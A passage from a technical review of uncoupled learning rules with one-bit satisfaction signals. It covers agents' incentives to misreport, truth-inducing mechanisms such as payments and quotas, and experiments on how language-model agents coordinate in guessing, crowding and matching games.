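Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is about uncoupled rules without chance or memory, so it doesn't cover DOEL, whose agents randomise, keep counters and exchange bits that depend on their payoffs. DOEL also relies on the game having a pure equilibrium within the agents' tolerances, which the games in the three-agent proof don't have. In the mismatching ring, at least one agent always gets a payoff of 0 and could gain about 1 by switching. If the tolerances are smaller than that gain, at least one agent sends a 0 after every phase, all counters stay at zero and the agents commit to arbitrary actions. Tolerances large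 enough to avoid this would let every joint action pass the equilibrium check.

Uncoupled agents that see each other's actions can follow Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule to find a pure equilibrium without sending any bits. DOEL's agents don't need to see each other's actions, and they look for the best equilibrium instead of stopping at the first one they find.

### What an agent gains by lying

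As under SBC-PE, an agent can gain weight by using a smaller $\varepsilon$ than the others. But in the dilemma with tolerances of 0.2, agent 1 would have to lower its $\varepsilon$ from 0.0055 to below about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ to make its lone defection the group's choice, and lying about its satisfaction is easier.

Suppose agent 1 signals discontent whenever it would prefer another outcome, so it sends a 1 only after defecting alone. Agent 2 follows the rule. When it cooperates against a defector, it could gain only 0.05 by switching, so it sends a 1 about 2 per cent of the time. About one phase in 197 is then unanimous, always with agent 1 defecting alone. If both agents lie in this way, they never agree. If they then commit to actions at random, they average 0.575 each.

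| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is honest | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.95 |
| Agent 1 lies | 0.95, 0.25 | 0.575, 0.575 |

Each agent does better by lying, whatever the other does, so the choice between honesty and lying is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Agents can also misstate their tolerances. If agent 1 uses 0.01 and agent 2 uses 0.2, agent 1 ends up defecting alone. If both use 0.01, both defect. The payoffs from choosing between these two tolerances are the same as in the original game.

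The liar needs to know only its own payoffs and the rule the others follow. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) study a similar weakness in Q-learning in *Strategizing against Q-learners*. They calculate how much an agent can gain by steering its opponents' learning algorithm when it knows what that algorithm is.

Agent 2 can't protect itself by choosing a different tolerance. It needs at least 0.15 to accept mutual cooperation, but less than 0.05 to reject cooperating against a defector. A payoff threshold of 0.3, which SBC-PE allows, would protect it. Agent 2 would then never approve a payoff of 0.25, and lying would earn agent 1 an average of 0.575 instead of 0.8.

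A low tolerance limits what an agent can gain by breaking away after the group has committed, but it doesn't stop agents from lying about which equilibrium is best. Suppose two agents get 0.6 and 0.9 if both choose X, 0.8 and 0.5 if both choose Y, and nothing otherwise. Honest agents settle on X, with a welfare of 1.5. If agent 1 always sends a 0 after X, they settle on Y, with a welfare of 1.3, and agent 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.6. Since Y is also an exact equilibrium, even a tolerance of zero would not stop this.

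### Making coarse signals truthful

Payments can give bidders a reason to answer a yes-or-no question truthfully. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) describes an auction in which two bidders, Alice and Bob, each say yes or no. Their values for the item are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Alice wins only if she says yes and Bob says no, and she then pays 1/3. Otherwise Bob wins, and he pays 2/3 if Alice said yes and nothing if she said no. Whatever the other bidder does, Alice does best to say yes exactly when her value is above 1/3, and Bob does best to say yes exactly when his is above 2/3. The winner's expected value is 0.648, compared with 0.667 if the bidders could send exact numbers.

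Without payments, honesty is easier to achieve when agents' preferences are as coarse as their messages. In approval voting, each voter marks any number of candidates as acceptable. According to *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019), voters with only two levels of utility have no reason to lie. This no longer holds when voters have finer preferences (*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, 2020). In the dilemma, agent 1 lies because it prefers 0.95 to 0.8, even though it might call both satisfactory.

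Quotas are another approach. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example in which two agents choose between two options and may care strongly or weakly. For a single decision, each would always claim to care strongly. If they face many independent decisions and may claim strong feelings only as often as they are likely to have them, they do best to save those claims for the decisions that matter most to them. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that with enough decisions, such quotas bring the agents close to any efficient target.

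A quota on 1s wouldn't protect DOEL in the dilemma, because all the bits feed into one decision. An honest agent 1 sends a 1 after about 29 per cent of phases, and it defects alone in 25 per cent of them. A dishonest agent 1 can meet the same quota by sending a 1 after every lone defection and the remaining 1s after mutual defection, and the group still commits to agent 1's lone defection.

Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, prove a more general limit for players who share radio channels and get nothing when they collide. If channel quality can differ between players in any way, no rule can both approach the highest total payoff and ensure that no player can gain a fixed amount per round by deviating. In the proof, a player acts as if its favourite channel were worth 1 to it and all others nothing. A rule that maximises total payoff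 when players are honest must then give it that channel. The lie in the dilemma works the same way, because agent 2 can't distinguish agent 1's false bits from the honest bits of an agent with different payoffs.

When each channel is equally good for everyone, the players can compare reports, discard the extreme ones and punish everybody if they detect tampering. For players with different preferences, Boursier and Perchet use a lower benchmark, random serial dictatorship, in which players choose channels in a random order. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, but the welfare guarantee is weak, at only about 0.7 for three players whose best assignment would give a total reward of 2.4.

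### Agents with one designer

A designer who controls all the agents can make them follow the rule. In distributed control, as *Game Theory and Control* (Marden and Shamma, 2018) describes it, engineers design both the game and the rules by which its players adapt. The owner of a wind farm can program every turbine to report honestly and has no reason not to, because only the total output matters. But the owner doesn't need the equilibrium check, since turbines that can't break away can use unlimited tolerances and reach higher welfare. The check is most useful for agents that report honestly during exploration but might later abandon a bad deal.

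Identical software doesn't guarantee honesty if the agents serve different users. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who enter their payoffs into learning agents that then play for them. In one example, two competing firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both tell their agents the truth, each earns a profit of 1/36. If one firm instead claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more and the other firm's agent produces less, which raises the first firm's profit to 1/32. When both firms choose their claims strategically, each claims 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

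## Language-model agents with only a group-level signal

The agents in the theorems follow a fixed learning rule. Researchers have recently begun to test agents built on large language models, which read a description of the game and write out their next move. The evidence is limited, and none of the experiments below has agents with private payoffs broadcast a satisfaction bit, so they test the theorems' conditions only indirectly.

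### Guessing a number together

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests groups of ten agents in a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and the prompt doesn't tell them how many others are playing.

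This feedback is one bit per round, but unlike a satisfied-or-not bit, it gives a direction. If the target is 183 and the agents learn only that they have missed it, random guessing takes about 330 rounds on average. With directions, ten agents that all halve the remaining range each round learn in five rounds that 18 each is too low and 19 each is too high. They then get stuck, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 183, three agents must guess 19 and the other seven 18. If each agent chose between 18 and 19 by tossing a coin, the group would succeed after about nine more rounds on average.

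Riedl compared three prompts, all of which told the agents to search by halving the range. The plain prompt added nothing else. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The last version combined personas with an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Riedl ran 200 groups with each prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found no significant difference in success. Smaller runs with other models gave these success rates:

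| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona, and consider the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With about 100 groups per cell, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen3, and adding an instruction to consider the other agents had no clear further benefit. The choice of personas made no detectable difference in the GPT-4.1 groups, which fits the idea that any lasting difference between agents helps them split up. The instruction to consider the others made the GPT-4.1 agents' guesses more informative about the group's next error, but the groups didn't win significantly more often.

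In earlier trials with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent.

Qwen3 often failed to produce a guess where identical searchers get stuck, when one number had been too low and the next one up too high. It kept rereading the instructions instead. Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

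Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared models with people in the same game, with a limit of 15 rounds, and counted unsolved games as 15. When players learned only the direction of the error, groups of two or three people took 9.3 rounds on average, while groups of copies of one model took between 6.7 and 9.0, depending on the model and prompt. With 10 to 17 players, people took 12.9 rounds and the models 12.4 to 14.6. With this coarser signal, the models did about as well as people, and slightly better in small groups.

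People did better than the models when the feedback gave the size of the error. Small human groups then needed 4.3 rounds, and the models between 5.0 and 11.3. A human group that was 100 too low typically added about 77, while a group of models added about 139 and overshot. The models also changed their guesses far more often. No model agent ever kept the same guess for a whole game, but 19 per cent of people in large groups did, which left fewer players to coordinate.

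Maini and colleagues then trained a small model to repeat its guesses. Training raised its probability of repeating a guess from near 0 to near 1, and the versions in between often solved the most games. This resembles the benefit of random switching in the reward ring, where some agents must hold still while others move. But the models acquired this behaviour through training rather than by playing, and unlike people, they didn't reliably improve from one game to the next.

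### Choosing the less crowded side

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) gave agents feedback closer to a satisfaction bit. Eleven agents each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side get 1 while the others get −1. Each agent sees which side won in the last three rounds, along with its own recent choices and payoffs. The average payoff is at best −0.09, when the agents split five to six, and −0.25 when they all choose by coin toss.

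Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weaker of two models, averaged −0.26, about the same as choosing by coin toss. Eleven copies of the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged −0.40. The stronger model's choices followed the recent history more predictably, and since all copies saw the same history, they tended to crowd onto the same side. In mixed groups with six copies of the stronger model and five of the weaker one, the stronger model averaged −0.46 and the weaker −0.13. The pilot was small, with two runs for each of the stronger model's figures and 50 analysed rounds per run.

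A better rule would also have difficulty here. At least six agents lose in every round, so a rule that stops only when every agent is satisfied would never stop. SBC-PE's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it requires a unique best outcome and here 924 splits are tied for best.

### Copies that must match or differ

Two agents are enough to show why the herding happens. Suppose each chooses X or Y, and both get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they match. Both are copies of one model, with the same prompt and no randomness. They make the same choice in the first round, so both get 0. They then have the same history, so they match again in every later round. A broadcast bit doesn't help, because both always send the same bit. More memory or better reasoning doesn't help either, because both copies still have the same memories and reach the same conclusions.

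If the game paid them for matching instead, the same two agents would succeed in the first round and never fail.

Randomness limits the damage. If each agent chooses X with probability $p$, independently of the other, they differ with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac12.$$

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version. If $N$ agents draw from the same distribution over $K$ options, they can all match with probability 1, but the probability that they all differ is at most

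$$\prod_{m=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right).$$

This bound applies to a single round. Agents that play repeatedly and keep their choice after a success need only two rounds on average in the X-and-Y game. They can also break the tie with messages, if the messages are random. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent sends a string of random bits and the agents divide the actions by the order of their strings. With one random bit per round, two agents send different bits after two rounds on average, and the one that sent a 1 can take X.

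Identical copies without randomness therefore can't make the independent random moves that the successful learning rules need, and giving them more time doesn't change this. The impossibility theorems still apply to these copies, because they cover agents with different rules as well as agents that all share one.

Yuan and colleagues tested two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on tasks with eight targets and a limit of ten steps. In one version the agents had to pick different targets in a step, and in the other they had to pick the same one. At temperature 0, they never completed the different-target version, even when the prompt called one agent Leader and the other Follower. At temperature 0.7, with a prompt that only asked for the most useful action, they completed 41 per cent of the different-target tasks and 97 per cent of the same-target tasks. Asking each agent to predict the other raised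 the different-target rate to 73 per cent but lowered the same-target rate to 87 per cent. When the prompt told the agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that belonged to their role, they completed at least 99 per cent of the tasks in both versions. However, the agents could also see each other's past actions, which gave them more information than a group-level signal alone.

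One-shot games show how much coordination comes from shared training alone. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city. When the reward was for giving the same answer as a partner, copies of one model agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When it was for giving a different answer, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for people. A higher temperature made the copies better at differing and worse at matching. Pairs of different models agreed less in both tasks. (Mixing models isn't a cure by itself, though, since the mixed groups in the guessing game did no better than the others.)

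Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that they were playing a single round against a copy of themselves. They scored results on a scale where 0 is the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, although the same models scored above 0 when matching was rewarded. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the actions had to differ. Copies that drew their actions from the same distribution could hardly score that high, so something must have distinguished them, presumably their labels as Player 1 and Player 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so copies cooperated at least part of the time without any signal or earlier rounds.

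### A light that could mean cat or dog

A shared signal is useful only if the agents read it the same way. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what it means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, at a loss of 5 points. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can quit for a small reward.

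If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, guessing from it yields 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Using the light is better only if Bob reads it correctly more than 75 per cent of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as "cat", so it did well with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 read "on" as "dog" in a game with Gemini, and each model described its own reading as the usual or natural one. When told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. In the remaining games it switched the light on for both animals, so the light carried no information.

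Shared training thus gave the bit a meaning in one model but not in another. Written principles worked better, as the agents consistently removed the wall when both their prompts warned against relying on arbitrary conventions. SBC-PE avoids this ambiguity because its rule fixes what the bit means. In a repeated game, the lack of a convention would mostly cause delay, since Alice and Bob could settle on a code after their first mistake if Alice used the light consistently.

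### What prior knowledge changes

Language models start a game with knowledge that an uncoupled agent lacks. In the guessing game, all agents learn from the prompt that they share one goal, so each knows what the others want. The agents are therefore not uncoupled, and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't apply.

An agent that sees only its own payoffs can still guess the other agents' payoffs. Given agent 1's payoffs in the running example, a model may recognise a prisoner's dilemma and assume that agent 2's payoffs mirror its own. Such a guess speeds up coordination in games where it is right. But the agent's behaviour still doesn't depend on agent 2's actual payoffs, so the agent remains uncoupled, and theorems about uncoupled learning in all games still apply to it.

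Babichenko's lower bound on time has a similar premise, that each agent's payoffs are private. If the context reveals those payoffs, the agents need to exchange fewer bits. Shared conventions can't reduce the time below the bound, because it holds for any procedure the agents agree on in advance.

What agents infer about each other can lead to different outcomes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tend to maximise the total payoff, and don't move toward Nash equilibrium, if the prompt mentions several rounds and makes clear that the game isn't zero-sum. But *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents that predict the others' next actions from past play and respond with their own best action eventually play close to an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma,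 that means mutual defection. (These agents remember past play, so Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem doesn't cover them.)

### Following a rule, and for how long

The guarantees for SBC-PE and for the rule of Marden and colleagues hold only if every agent follows the prescribed rule. According to *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, most models can follow an explicit instruction to play a best response. Models may find it harder to randomise their moves. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number in every round that it could use or ignore. An agent could have used the number as a fair coin by choosing A whenever it was below one half, but the stronger model's choices matched that rule only 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The weaker model mentioned the number in 88 per cent of its explanations, but its choices matched the rule in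 only 52 per cent of cases. The prompt didn't tell the models to randomise, so these results don't show that they would disobey such an instruction.

An agent that departs from a rule is still subject to an impossibility theorem that covers every rule of that kind. Designers could avoid such departures by having ordinary software draw the random actions and bits, and using the model only to judge how good each outcome is.

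The number of rounds is a harder constraint to overcome. The guessing games with people and models ended after 15 rounds and the crowding game after 100, but SBC-PE's guarantee can require about 180,000 even in the prisoner's dilemma. A short game doesn't remove any premise of the impossibility theorems, but it makes a guarantee about the long run useless. With so few rounds, agents would do better to go through the joint actions one by one, each broadcasting its payoff, but at seven bits per payoff and two actions per agent, 100 rounds are enough for only three agents.
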